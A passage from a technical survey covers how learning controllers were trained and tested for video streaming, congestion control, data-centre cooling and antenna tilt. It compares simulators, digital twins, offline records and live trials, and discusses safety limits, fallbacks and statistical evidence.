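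The broadband recordings had a quite different distribution of speeds from Puffer's connections, which could explain Pensieve's poor results. So the group retrained Pensieve in simulation on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers and ran it in January 2020, in a comparison of 244,028 streams. The new Pensieve did better than the old one but was still significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu.

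Fresh recordings also mattered little, as the later three-year comparison confirmed. Over 490,596 streams, the version of Fugu that the group retrained every day did no better than copies frozen in February, March, April and May 2019. Two weeks of good records from the live Internet were apparently enough to train Fugu, which could then go a long time without retraining. The researchers cautioned that a new kind of network could still make an old predictor inaccurate.

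### Why replaying a recording is not live interaction

A recorded speed depends partly on what the algorithm was sending at the time. A connection takes a moment to reach full speed, and a small chunk may finish before then. Pensieve's simulator replayed recorded speeds as if they depended only on the connection.

If a link takes 0.3 seconds to start and then carries 8 megabits per second, a 0.4-megabit chunk takes 0.35 seconds, so the recorded speed is about 1.1 megabits per second. An 11-megabit chunk takes about 1.7 seconds, at an apparent 6.6 megabits per second. Suppose a cautious algorithm sent only small chunks while the recording was made, and the recording is then used to test a bolder algorithm. At the recorded speed, the simulator will calculate that the 11-megabit chunk takes almost ten seconds. A learner trained in this simulator would avoid large chunks because they appear to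 cause long stalls, although the real link could easily deliver them.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in Puffer's data. Puffer assigns viewers to algorithms at random, so two algorithms should meet the same mix of connections. Yet the speeds recorded under BBA and under BOLA2, another streaming algorithm, had clearly different distributions. When Alomar and colleagues replayed BOLA2's recordings to predict how full BBA's buffer would be, the predicted levels resembled BOLA2's more than BBA's. A neural network trained to predict the buffer from the same data made the same error.

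CausalSim's correction treats each recorded speed as the result of both a hidden condition, such as the link's true capacity, and the algorithm's choice. One neural network estimates the hidden condition from the record, and another predicts the result of combining that condition with any given choice. These two networks alone could fit the records even if the estimated condition still contained traces of the old algorithm. A third network is therefore trained to predict from the estimated condition which algorithm was running. Because algorithms were assigned at random, the true conditions contain no information about this. If the third network predicts better than chance, the estimate still contains information about the algorithm, and training pushes the first network to remove it. To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim estimates the condition at each moment of an old recording and predicts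 the result of the new algorithm's choice.

The data came from about 230,000 slow streams over ten months. Alomar and colleagues held back one algorithm at a time and used the records of the others to predict how much it would stall. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2 to 28%, compared with 49 to 68% for plain replay and 29 to 187% for the ordinary neural network. However, CausalSim ranked two very similar algorithms in the wrong order.

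A more convincing test followed on the live site, Puffer. An algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA there, and the researchers suspected bad settings. In two days they simulated over 150 variants of the two algorithms, which would have taken years to test on real viewers. CausalSim predicted that BOLA1 with better settings would stall less than BBA, while plain replay, which is biased, predicted that the same variant would stall 34% more. On Puffer the new variant stalled about 30% less than BBA at similar picture quality, so an engineer relying on plain replay would have rejected a good algorithm.

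CausalSim must be trained on data from a randomised live trial, so it can extend live evidence but not replace it. It also assumes that the algorithm's choices don't affect the hidden conditions. This assumption is reasonable when one viewer's stream is a small part of the traffic, but much less reasonable when the network adjusts to each user's activity.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation catches up

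Reinforcement learning in simulation can produce an algorithm that beats simple rules on the real Internet, although the 2020 results from Puffer seemed to show that it could not. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, trained a new algorithm called Gelato by reinforcement learning, in a simulator that replayed 40,000 of Puffer's recordings, and ran it on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. Gelato stalled 81% less than BBA, 78% less than a frozen copy of Fugu and 75% less than the BOLA1 variant tuned with CausalSim, and it had better picture quality than all three. The comparison covered 58.9 years of video, and the differences are far too large to be chance.

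Patel and colleagues attribute much of the success to the choice of recordings the learner practised on. Fewer than 6.5% of Puffer's recordings had an average speed below the average bitrate of the best picture. Almost any policy does well on the rest, so a learner that draws recordings at random spends nearly all its time on situations from which it learns little. Their method sorts the recordings into groups of similar connections and draws from rare groups more often. Compared with the CausalSim variant, Gelato stalled 45% less in the live trial when trained on random draws and 75% less when trained on balanced draws. Balancing alone therefore removed more than half of the stalls that remained with random draws. The rest of the improvement presumably came from Gelato's network and inputs and from a reward based on picture quality, which Pensieve had lacked.

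Gelato's simulator did not correct for the bias that CausalSim removes. So replay bias can lead to badly wrong conclusions, as it did with BOLA1, but it doesn't always prevent a good policy from transferring. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which only bounds the worst case.

These results come from one server at Stanford and viewers in the United States. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) tested learned algorithms on unfamiliar networks. It trained Pensieve and two newer learned algorithms on recordings from five datasets, and all three did about equally well on test recordings of the same kind. On 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi recordings from elsewhere, they lost their lead to hand-written algorithms. Averaged over nine datasets, none of the three matched RobustMPC.

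He and Liu's remedy is to continue the design work after deployment. Five existing algorithms stay fixed, and a language model rewrites only the short list of rules that decides which one to use. Each time a new kind of network appears, the system replays old and new recordings in a simulator. It accepts the rewritten rules only if they raise the average score and don't lower the score on any network by more than a small margin. The average score rose from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for RobustMPC alone. A small neural network that chose among the algorithms instead, and was retrained without the acceptance test, got worse on the networks it had started with. The new rules also stayed ahead in a real video player, but they have not been used by the public, and the acceptance test relies on the kind of replay that CausalSim was built to correct.

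### What live evidence costs

The simulator's great advantage is that it can run two algorithms on exactly the same connection. Live viewers differ enormously, a few bad connections cause most of the stalls, and which algorithm gets them is a matter of chance. The Stanford group calculated that even a year of video for each algorithm would not be enough to distinguish a 20% difference in stalling from chance at 95% confidence. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of about 10 to 15% from experiments lasting hours or days.

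The same group estimated that reliably distinguishing between algorithms that differ by 15% takes about two years of video. Puffer was then streaming about 60 days of video per day, so one such comparison would occupy the entire site for at least twelve days. Reinforcement learning works by changing a policy slightly and checking whether the reward went up, many thousands of times. Learning directly from live viewers on a site of that size would therefore be far too slow, even if viewers tolerated the stalls.

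The limit depends on the size of the audience. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has about 400 million daily users who each spend about two hours a day on it, or roughly 95,000 years of use every day in total. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system called LingXi, which Kuaishou tested on 8% of its traffic. LingXi reduced stalling by 1.3% and raised viewing time by 0.15%, changes too small for Puffer to detect. For viewers on slow connections, it reduced stalling by about 15%.

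Like Fugu, LingXi uses learning for only a narrow task. A neural network predicts whether a particular viewer will give up after a stall. The system simulates playback under different settings, uses the predictions to find the settings most likely to keep that viewer watching, and passes them to an existing bitrate algorithm, which still chooses the bitrate. Viewers differ in how much stalling they tolerate. About a fifth of Kuaishou's users tolerate hardly any, while another fifth will sit through more than five seconds.

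Jia and colleagues also ran a five-day live test of three algorithms, one tuned for picture quality, one tuned to avoid stalls and one in between. The standard score, which takes picture quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and changes in quality, much as Fugu's planner does, clearly separated the three. Total viewing time showed no significant difference. An algorithm trained in a simulator can therefore score much higher without any measurable change in how long people watch, and only a live trial could have revealed that.

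A Stanford ethics board ruled that Puffer was not human-subjects research. Its viewers had signed up for a study, and the possible harm was that their video would sometimes freeze. For two months, though, some of them unknowingly received a version of Fugu that stalled far more than the alternatives. Live trials on software users could do more harm, because those users rely on an assistant to get their work done.

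### Decisions that take time

Congestion control works beneath bitrate selection, making faster decisions about how quickly a computer should send data into a shared network. Learning has been slower to reach production here. Meta's *Open-sourcing mvfst-rl, a research platform for managing network congestion with reinforcement learning* said the company knew of no reinforcement-learning system for congestion control in production at the time. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, still described the field as being in its early days. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) describes a commercial system with uses in streaming, gaming and connected cars. It is built on PCC Vivace, a research protocol that learns while it runs, which the system's developers had to modify to make it suitable for these services.

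Simulators are particularly weak at modelling decisions this fast. In *Emulation vs Simulation*, Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues (2026) ran the same congestion-control algorithms in a simulator and in an emulator, over imitations of paths through low-orbit satellites, where delay and capacity change every few seconds. The simulator's clock stops while a learned controller computes its next action, so even a slow neural network's actions take effect at the instant of the observation they are based on. On a real machine, data keeps flowing while the controller computes. If a decision takes 20 milliseconds on a link of 100 megabits per second, another 250 kilobytes are sent before it takes effect. A controller trained with the paused clock is first exposed to this delay in deployment.

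Valentine and colleagues infer the problem from how simulators work and did not measure its effect. When two data flows competed for a link in their tests, a learned controller called Orca shared the capacity much more evenly in simulation than in emulation, while most of the conventional algorithms behaved similarly in both. But the simulated Orca had also been trained with a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the simulator's clock. They recommend training in simulation and testing in emulation, where the controller's computing delay is real. The delay hardly matters for choosing a bitrate, because Fugu's predictor needs less than a third of a millisecond once every two seconds.

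Emulators that replay recordings can also mislead, and on mobile networks the problem goes beyond the start-up effect in Puffer's data. A 5G base station divides its capacity anew every half millisecond, giving more to users with more data waiting. Wan, Xie and Jamieson (*CellTwin*, 2026) streamed a video over a live T-Mobile network while a second, greedy data flow competed with it. Video downloads come in bursts with pauses between them, so the base station gave most of the capacity to the greedy flow, and the video settled at a low bitrate. An emulator called CellReplay had recorded the same situation by sending as much data as it could, so it received about half the capacity. When the researchers replayed that recording to the video player, the player went up to 4K.

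CellTwin imitates the base station's decisions instead of replaying their results. Wan and colleagues used four phones and a radio receiver to collect 237 two-minute sessions from the live network, then trained neural networks to predict how much capacity each user would get, given the data waiting and the signal quality. The emulator responds to what an application does. Its designers call it a digital twin, but it doesn't control the real network, so it would fail the strict test for one.

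The emulator was tested by running the same applications in it and on the live network, then comparing the distributions of the results. Errors are percentages of the live average. For the bitrates that streaming algorithms chose, the error was under 5% for three algorithms and 5.9% for a fourth. For video calls, the error in the target bitrate was 23%, compared with more than 55% for the two replay emulators. With two to four users on different applications, average errors were about 10 to 22% for speed and about 20 to 27% for delay.

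Of the streaming measures, CellTwin was least accurate at predicting the level of the playback buffer, with errors of 15 to 48%. The replay emulators were even less accurate, but CellTwin's errors still matter because video stalls when the buffer runs out. An engineer could probably trust CellTwin to predict which bitrate an algorithm will choose, but should be much more careful with its predictions of stalls. The model also covers only downloads on T-Mobile's network. Modeling another operator, or a change in T-Mobile's scheduling, would require new recordings and another week of training on four high-end processors.

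## Data-centre cooling: learning on a running plant within fixed limits

Overheating can damage servers, so data-centre operators let a controller experiment on a working cooling plant only within fixed limits. These limits prevent many bad trials but also restrict what the controller can learn.

### Saving energy without overheating

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. In a typical data centre, chillers and cooling towers cool water, and pumps carry it to air-handling units near the servers. Fans in these units blow air past the cold pipes and into the aisles between the racks. A controller sets the fan speeds and the valves that let water into each unit, and sometimes the chillers and pumps as well. It is meant to save energy while keeping the air within agreed limits. At the data centre that Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, air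 entering the servers must stay between 18 and 27 °C.

A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at 80% speed needs only about half its full power. Overcooling therefore wastes a lot of energy, but slower fans leave less margin if the servers suddenly get busy. The controls also affect one another. Running the cooling towers harder uses more energy but reduces the energy the chillers need, and the best balance changes with the weather and the load.

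Conventional controllers are simple and conservative. Each air-handling unit usually has its own controller, which an engineer tunes by hand and which responds only to nearby sensors. Some units can end up running at full power while others do very little.

Cooling takes 7 to 30% of a data centre's energy, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026). The most efficient operators have little cooling energy left to save. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every 100 used by the computing equipment. Cutting that overhead by a tenth would lower total energy use by only 0.8%.

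### Three hours of experiments at Google

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a Google controller that learned on the server floor of a working data centre, without a simulator. Every 30 seconds for three hours, a program changed the fan speed and valve opening of each of many dozens of air-handling units by a small random amount. For each control u, the rule was

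new u = old u + v, kept between u_min and u_max

where v was a random number between −Δ and Δ. Past records suggested a safe range for each control, and the cap Δ was there because large changes wear out the hardware. The text of the paper doesn't give numbers for either limit. Small steps can still cover a lot of ground. Over 360 of them, a control typically drifts by about 11Δ if it doesn't meet the edge of its range.

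The program used these data to fit a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of readings and settings. Three hours of data was enough because the model assumed that each sensor responds only to nearby units and that units in similar positions behave alike. The controller used the model to plan ahead, much as Fugu does for video, and replanned every 30 seconds.

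Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the random experiments were necessary. They fitted a second model to a week of ordinary records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data, and used each model to control the floor for about a day. The planner's own measure of fan and water use was 7% higher with the second model than with the first. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about how the plant behaved under other conditions. A third model learned from three hours in which the controller always applied the settings it currently estimated to be best, with no deliberate experiments, and the measure was 27% higher than with the first model. Weather and load differed between the days, but the model from the random experiments scored lowest on this measure in all four combinations of water temperature and server load.

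The new controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by 6% compared with the existing controllers when it aimed for the same targets, and by about 9% when it controlled the temperature of the cold aisles directly. Part of that 9% depends on running slightly closer to the limits. When the water was cool and the load low, the new controller did about 12% worse than the existing ones on the planner's measure. The comparison set a single day against a week, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

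A separate Google system works on the chillers and cooling towers, and its reported savings are much larger. In 2016 it began making recommendations, which operators carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that it now controlled the cooling directly. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 figure, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy, the industry's best-known benchmark. The trade publication Cooling Post put the average saving under direct control at about 30%. But outsiders can't reproduce these results, as *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes about the 40% figure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

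### Two commercial buildings

The best public account of how that Google system works is Luo, Paduraru and colleagues' paper on its successor, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It describes an algorithm "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers", which partly answers the survey's doubt. The team ran the algorithm on two chiller plants with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

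Every five minutes the learner chose 12 settings, each within a permitted range. At one site it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), run one to three cooling towers, and set a flow of 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute for the water that carries heat away from the chillers. In all, 59 constraints applied to the learner's actions and 24 to the resulting sensor readings.

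To choose an action, the program first generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied every action constraint. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained readings over the next 15 minutes for each combination. The program discarded any action for which

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose a water temperature must stay at or below 45 °F. An action with a prediction of 44.5 and a spread of 0.3 is allowed, but one with a cooler prediction of 44.2 and a spread of 1.0 is rejected because its spread is too large. The program usually chose the allowed action with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored by counting uncertainty about energy use in an action's favour. The networks retrained daily on the latest data.

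The plant's existing rule-based controller was the fallback. It ran the plant by default until an operator switched control to the learner. It took over again automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also stop the learner by hand, and a person at Trane then had to switch it back on.

The learner saved about 9% of the plant's energy at the university and 13% at the mixed-use site. This is stronger evidence than Google's one-day test because each trial lasted three months, the learner and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and load. They had also tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings would probably be larger compared with an average plant's controller. But both trials took place between seasons, and the learner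 saved least in hot weather and under high load, when overheating is also most likely.

Most of the practical difficulties concerned constraints and data. The facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody could list all the unacceptable ones in advance. Some constraints contradicted one another and left the learner with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

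The records from the old controller were also too uniform to learn from. Networks trained on them predicted energy use fairly well but ignored the actions altogether. The team found this by checking whether the predictions changed sensibly when a single setting changed. They then trained only on data from the learner's own periods of control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

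Sensors drifted, and equipment lost efficiency as it got dirty. Actions took effect at very different speeds. A change in water flow worked within minutes, but the plant had to avoid turning a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. A hand-written rule therefore chose how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each remedy helped, because every comparison would have needed another long trial on the plant.

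### Meta's controller, trained in a simulator

Meta avoided live experiments. In a post about its simulator, Meta (2022) warned that "a single miscalculation could cause issues like power loss events". The simulator uses physics and the building's shape, materials and equipment to calculate temperatures and energy use.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a program that starts from a real past situation, tries many airflow settings in a simulator, and trains the policy on the ones that earned the most reward. Unlike a live experiment within limits, the program can also train the policy for weather and loads that the data centre has never experienced, and for a new building with no operating history.

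Meta's policy has directly controlled the airflow at one group of data centres since 2021. On average it cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and temperatures stayed within their limits. If the fans' power varies with the cube of the airflow, a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less air. The policy sets only the airflow, so it has few ways to exploit errors in the simulator. Meta compared the new settings with the old controller's but did not describe a trial that alternated between them by day, so the 20% is less certain than Luo and colleagues' figures. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other data centres.

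### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best documented recent deployment. The team trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms of a Chinese data centre, without live experiments or a simulator, then let it control the air-handling units there during 2024. The operator allowed it to control four units at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. The units used 14 to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption, and the cold aisles never exceeded their temperature limit in over 2,000 hours.

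That success seems to contradict the Google teams' experience with ordinary records. But Zhan and colleagues had far more records than Lazic and colleagues did, and they built physical laws and the room's layout into their model. Exploration may matter less where such knowledge is available. They also tried rival methods in a small test room with 22 servers. Two of these methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm, which no operator would have accepted in the real data centre.

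Zhang and colleagues trained their policies in a digital twin. Their design checks each proposed action in the twin before the plant carries it out, and an expert can approve or change the action. The best policy saved 4.09% in the twin, but they did not measure the saving on the plant. On past records, the twin's error in total cooling power averaged 1.86%, nearly half the saving.

| System | Where the controller learned | Reported saving | Test |
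|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | Live, three hours of experiments | 6–9% of floor cooling cost | One day against one week |
| Two commercial buildings | Live, with daily retraining | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Three months each, alternating days |
| Meta | Simulator | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | Live at one pilot region since 2021 |
| Chinese data centre | Past records | 14–21% of air-unit energy, relative to server load | Over 2,000 hours live |
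| DCVerse | Digital twin | 4.09% of cooling energy | In the twin only |

The percentages are shares of different totals. In the first Chinese server room, the air-handling units used only 4.4% as much energy as the servers, so the best result there, a 21% cut in the units' energy use, saved about 1% of what the servers used. Uptime Institute warns that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. More trials are under way, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reported one due to start in July 2026. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment still lags behind the algorithms.

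### A procedure for live exploration

An operator who wants a controller to learn on a running plant can combine these teams' precautions:

1. Set a permitted range for every control, starting with settings the plant has already used safely.
2. Give each known harm its own measure and limit, separate from the reward.
3. Cap how far a control can move in one step.
4. Return control to a trusted fallback if the learner breaks a limit or has no permitted action.
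5. Let a person take over at any time, and require a person to switch the learner back on.
6. Widen the ranges, or hand over more equipment, only after a period without trouble.

Software can guarantee that each setting stays in its permitted range by checking it before the plant receives it, but a combination of permitted settings may still cause harm. These checks also protect only against harms that somebody has thought of. Luo and colleagues held many discussions and had 59 constraints, yet they were still correcting their list of constraints during the trial.

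A separate limit on harm is safer than a penalty inside the reward. If the penalty for one degree of overheating is 5 points and the energy saved is worth 6, the learner will overheat the room. With a separate limit, no saving can make up for a breach. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants. But a limit on future temperature depends on a prediction. If the real temperature is normally distributed around the prediction, with a standard deviation equal to the spread of the ten networks' predictions, an action that only just passes Luo and colleagues' test will still break the limit about 16% of the time. The limit also depends on the sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F too high, and the learner correctly compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F. If the thermometer used to check the limit had been wrong,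 the learner would have kept to the wrong temperature.

Small steps leave time to notice a problem if their effects appear quickly. But air and water take a while to warm up, so a controller can make several more bad changes before a sensor shows the result of the first.

The same delay affects the fallback to the old controller. Suppose a room warms by 0.2 °C a minute and the old controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. To keep the room below 27 °C, the old controller has to take over before it reaches 26 °C. The old controller must also be able to recover from conditions it would never have created itself, and engineers may never have tested it under those conditions.

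Human takeover is the only precaution that can catch a harm missing from the list, since facility managers recognise trouble that they can't define beforehand. But somebody has to be watching, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, while Google's server-floor controller makes 2,880. In industry surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of operators who trusted AI with such decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

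All these limits also prevent a learner from getting the experience it would need to handle the situations they exclude. A controller that has never let a room approach 27 °C has no data on how fast the room warms from there, or on which action cools it soonest. Tight limits can also rule out good actions. Luo and colleagues several times found that the old controller was saving energy with settings the learner was forbidden to use, so they relaxed the constraints.

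### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that an operator wants to show that a controller fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1 in 10,000:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

As a rule of thumb, n decisions without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure, or 104 days at one decision every five minutes. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,400 decisions, or 165 days.

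Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions would mean about ten failures a year at one plant. Showing that the rate is below one a year takes three years without a failure. The 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre amount to about 24,000 decisions, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 8,000. Google's three hours of experiments contained 360 steps, which could at best show a rate below 1 in 120. That record was far too short to show that the experiments were safe, so any confidence in their safety had to come from the limits.

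The calculation assumes that decisions are independent and that conditions stay the same, but neither is quite true of a cooling plant. A hot afternoon or a faulty sensor affects many decisions in a row. If all 12 decisions in an hour succeed or fail together, 30,000 decisions count as only 2,500 trials, and the operator can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 830. A clean record from October to January is also weak evidence that the system will be safe in July.

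Learning changes the policy being tested. Luo and colleagues' controller retrained every night, so 104 days of operation would have tested 104 slightly different policies for 288 decisions each. An operator can freeze the policy so that all the results apply to the same one, but then the controller stops learning.

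## Mobile-phone networks: antenna control learned in a digital twin

A mobile-phone antenna that points the wrong way changes the interference in the cells around it and can leave callers without a signal. Operators have been reluctant to let a learning system experiment on a working network, so researchers have tried to train it with digital twins and records of past decisions.

### What tilting an antenna does

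A mast typically carries three antennas, each serving an area called a cell. The operator can change the vertical angle of an antenna's beam by remote command. Researchers at Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, and KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, studied this control in simulation. In the network that Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the antennas stand 32 metres high and point between 1 and 16 degrees below the horizontal. On flat ground, the centre of the beam lands at a distance of

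height / tan(tilt)

which is about 1,830 metres at 1 degree, 460 metres at 4 degrees, 370 metres at 5 degrees and 110 metres at 16 degrees.

Tilting an antenna down strengthens the signal near its mast and sends less interference into neighbouring cells, so the cell can carry more data. But it also weakens the signal at the cell's edge and may leave a gap that no antenna covers. The best tilt for one antenna therefore depends on its neighbours, which may have to tilt up to fill the gap. Most operators set the tilt with hand-written rules. Based on a few measures of a cell's coverage, capacity and interference, a rule tilts the antenna up or down by a small step or leaves it unchanged.

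Unrestricted exploration of antenna tilts would hurt network performance. In the simulation by Vannella and colleagues, random choices fell short of the best policy by more than five times as much as the existing rule did. They wrote in 2020 that the risk of such losses had kept reinforcement learning for tilt out of live networks.

Trial and error on a live network is also slow. Traffic varies with the hour and the day of the week, so an operator needs days of measurements to judge one change. A learner that made a change every four or five days could try about 80 a year.

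### Building a twin of a network

A network twin has to compute the signal each phone would receive at a different antenna tilt and how much data the phone would then get. Engineers build the twin from several models, each of which adds its own errors.

*Site geometry* covers the positions, heights and directions of the antennas and the shapes of the buildings around them. Ericsson's *Digital twins*, a 2022 company post, reports that more than 20 documents may describe the equipment at a single site, which makes mistakes likely. The company instead measures sites with laser scanners, cameras and drones. If the twin has the wrong height for an antenna, every signal it calculates for that antenna will be wrong.

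*Radio propagation* is how the signal weakens and bounces on its way to the phone. The simulator in *A Graph Attention Learning Approach to Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2021) models it with Okumura-Hata, a standard formula for average signal loss over distance that doesn't represent individual buildings. Ray tracing is more detailed because it follows each path from antenna to phone as the signal reflects off walls, so it needs the shape and material of every surface.

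Ray tracing is extremely sensitive to small errors in the twin's geometry, as Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*. At 1,800 megahertz, a common frequency for 4G, a radio wave is about 17 centimetres long. If a wall in the twin is 4 centimetres out of place, the reflected path can be 8 centimetres too long. That is about half a wavelength, enough to make two signals cancel in the twin when they strengthen each other in reality.

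*Traffic* models specify how much data people want and when. The 2021 simulator assumes that every user always has data waiting. Tao and colleagues warn that a controller trained on steady traffic can learn a rigid policy that fails when real traffic comes in bursts.

*User movement* is often simulated even more crudely. In the antenna-tilt study by Yu and colleagues, users take random steps forward, back, left or right, while real people follow roads and gather in stations.

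*Live measurements* connect the twin to the real network. *Cellular Network Capacity and Coverage Enhancement with MDT Data* (2022) describes a training environment for controlling antenna tilt. It combines signal reports from customers' phones on the network of TIM, an Italian operator, with electromagnetic simulation and the network's performance figures. Phones only report from places where people take them, and only under the tilts in use at the time. Reports also arrive late, so the twin may show a moving user at an earlier position.

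Training needs a twin that runs fast, so more detail in every part isn't always better. Ericsson's engineers had to choose what to model so that their twin was accurate but simple enough to run for a large network.

### Learning from the operator's records

Operators already have many records of past tilts and what followed, and learning from those avoids the twin's errors. *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020) used 309,435 records from working 4G networks. Each record contains a cell's coverage and capacity readings, the tilt change that the existing rule made, and a loss that measures how much worse the cell then became, with negative values for improvement.

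The simplest form of off-policy evaluation gives extra weight to recorded actions that a new policy would take more often than the old rule did:

estimated loss = average over all records of (new policy's probability of the action / old rule's probability of it) × recorded loss

Suppose there are 1,000 records of cells in similar condition. The old rule nearly always left the antenna's tilt unchanged, while the new policy would tilt it down half the time.

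| Action | Records | Old rule's probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 900 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Tilt down | 80 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.25 | −0.10 |
| Tilt up | 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

The old rule's average loss was (80 × −0.10 + 20 × 0.05) / 1,000 = −0.007. The new policy's estimated loss, obtained without running it, is (80 × 6.25 × −0.10) / 1,000 = −0.05, so it should improve these cells about seven times as much as the old rule did.

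The estimate gets less reliable as the new policy departs from the old rule. For a policy that always tilted up, the estimate would depend on only 20 records, each with a weight of 50. If chance variation in traffic gives single records a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of those 20 is uncertain by about 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 it is supposed to measure.

Vannella and colleagues compared this reweighting with a direct method, in which a neural network learns to predict each action's loss and the policy picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. The direct method is less sensitive to noise in the records, but its predictions can be wrong for actions that the old rule rarely took. They trained policies both ways on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. The old rule scored −0.0001, the reweighted policy −0.025 and the direct policy −0.103.

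These gains are probably much too large. The test score, as printed in the paper, divides by the number of records in which the new policy agrees with the recorded action, while the usual formula divides by the total number of records. In the example above, a policy that always tilted down would score −1.25, although its average loss is −0.10. The score has the right sign, but it overstates the performance of policies that often depart from the old rule. On a test set with equal numbers of all three actions, the reweighted policy's lead over the old rule was smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

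The weights are also a weakness, because the researchers had to estimate the old rule's probabilities from the records. This works only if the records contain everything that affected both the rule's choice and the result. The test data came from a real network, which is a strength, but nobody ran the new policies on one.

### Changing the rule only where records support it

Safe policy improvement uses the old policy, the one that produced the records, as a fallback. It aims to guarantee, with high probability, that the new policy will do better than the old one (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*).

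In the version that Ericsson and KTH used for antenna tilt, the method counts how often each action was recorded in each condition. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the old rule did. The remaining probability can be divided among the other actions in any way. In the example, a threshold of 50 would fix only the frequency of tilting up, so the new policy would tilt up 2% of the time and could tilt down the other 98%. A threshold of 100 would also fix the frequency of tilting down, making the new policy identical to the old rule. Nadjahi and colleagues soften this all-or-nothing test by allowing small changes in how often the policy takes actions with few records, and larger changes for actions with many.

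Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues tested the threshold version in a simulator with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. Operators use the old rule in real networks, but the simulator produced both the records and the test results. With only 100 records, the new policy closed 87% of the gap between the old rule and the best policy. It also did better than the old rule in the worst 5% of runs.

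The weak point is the threshold, which somebody has to choose. When the records came from the hand-written rule, performance varied greatly with the threshold, especially in the worst-served cell. Such a rule nearly always takes the same action in the same condition, so there are few records of the alternatives. The tilt readings are also continuous, so the same condition almost never occurs twice and the learner has to use approximate counts, although the mathematical guarantee was proved for exact counts.

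### Choosing how much real data to collect

The two-level method by Yu and colleagues mixes real data with data from a digital twin. One learner sets the antenna tilts, and another sets the share of real data.

The learner observes the users' positions, sets the tilt of three antennas, and receives a reward equal to the users' total data rate. Its training allows for errors in the positions, which can change how likely the policy is to choose a given action. Part of the training assumes the worst case, using the lowest probability an error could cause for an action that turned out well and the highest for one that turned out badly. This favours policies that still work when the positions are slightly wrong.

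After each round of training, the other learner looks at the tilt learner's average reward and training loss, then chooses what fraction of the next round's data should come from the real network. If collection takes longer than the limit of 150 time units, its own reward is

average reward of the tilt learner − 0.005 × (collection time − 150)

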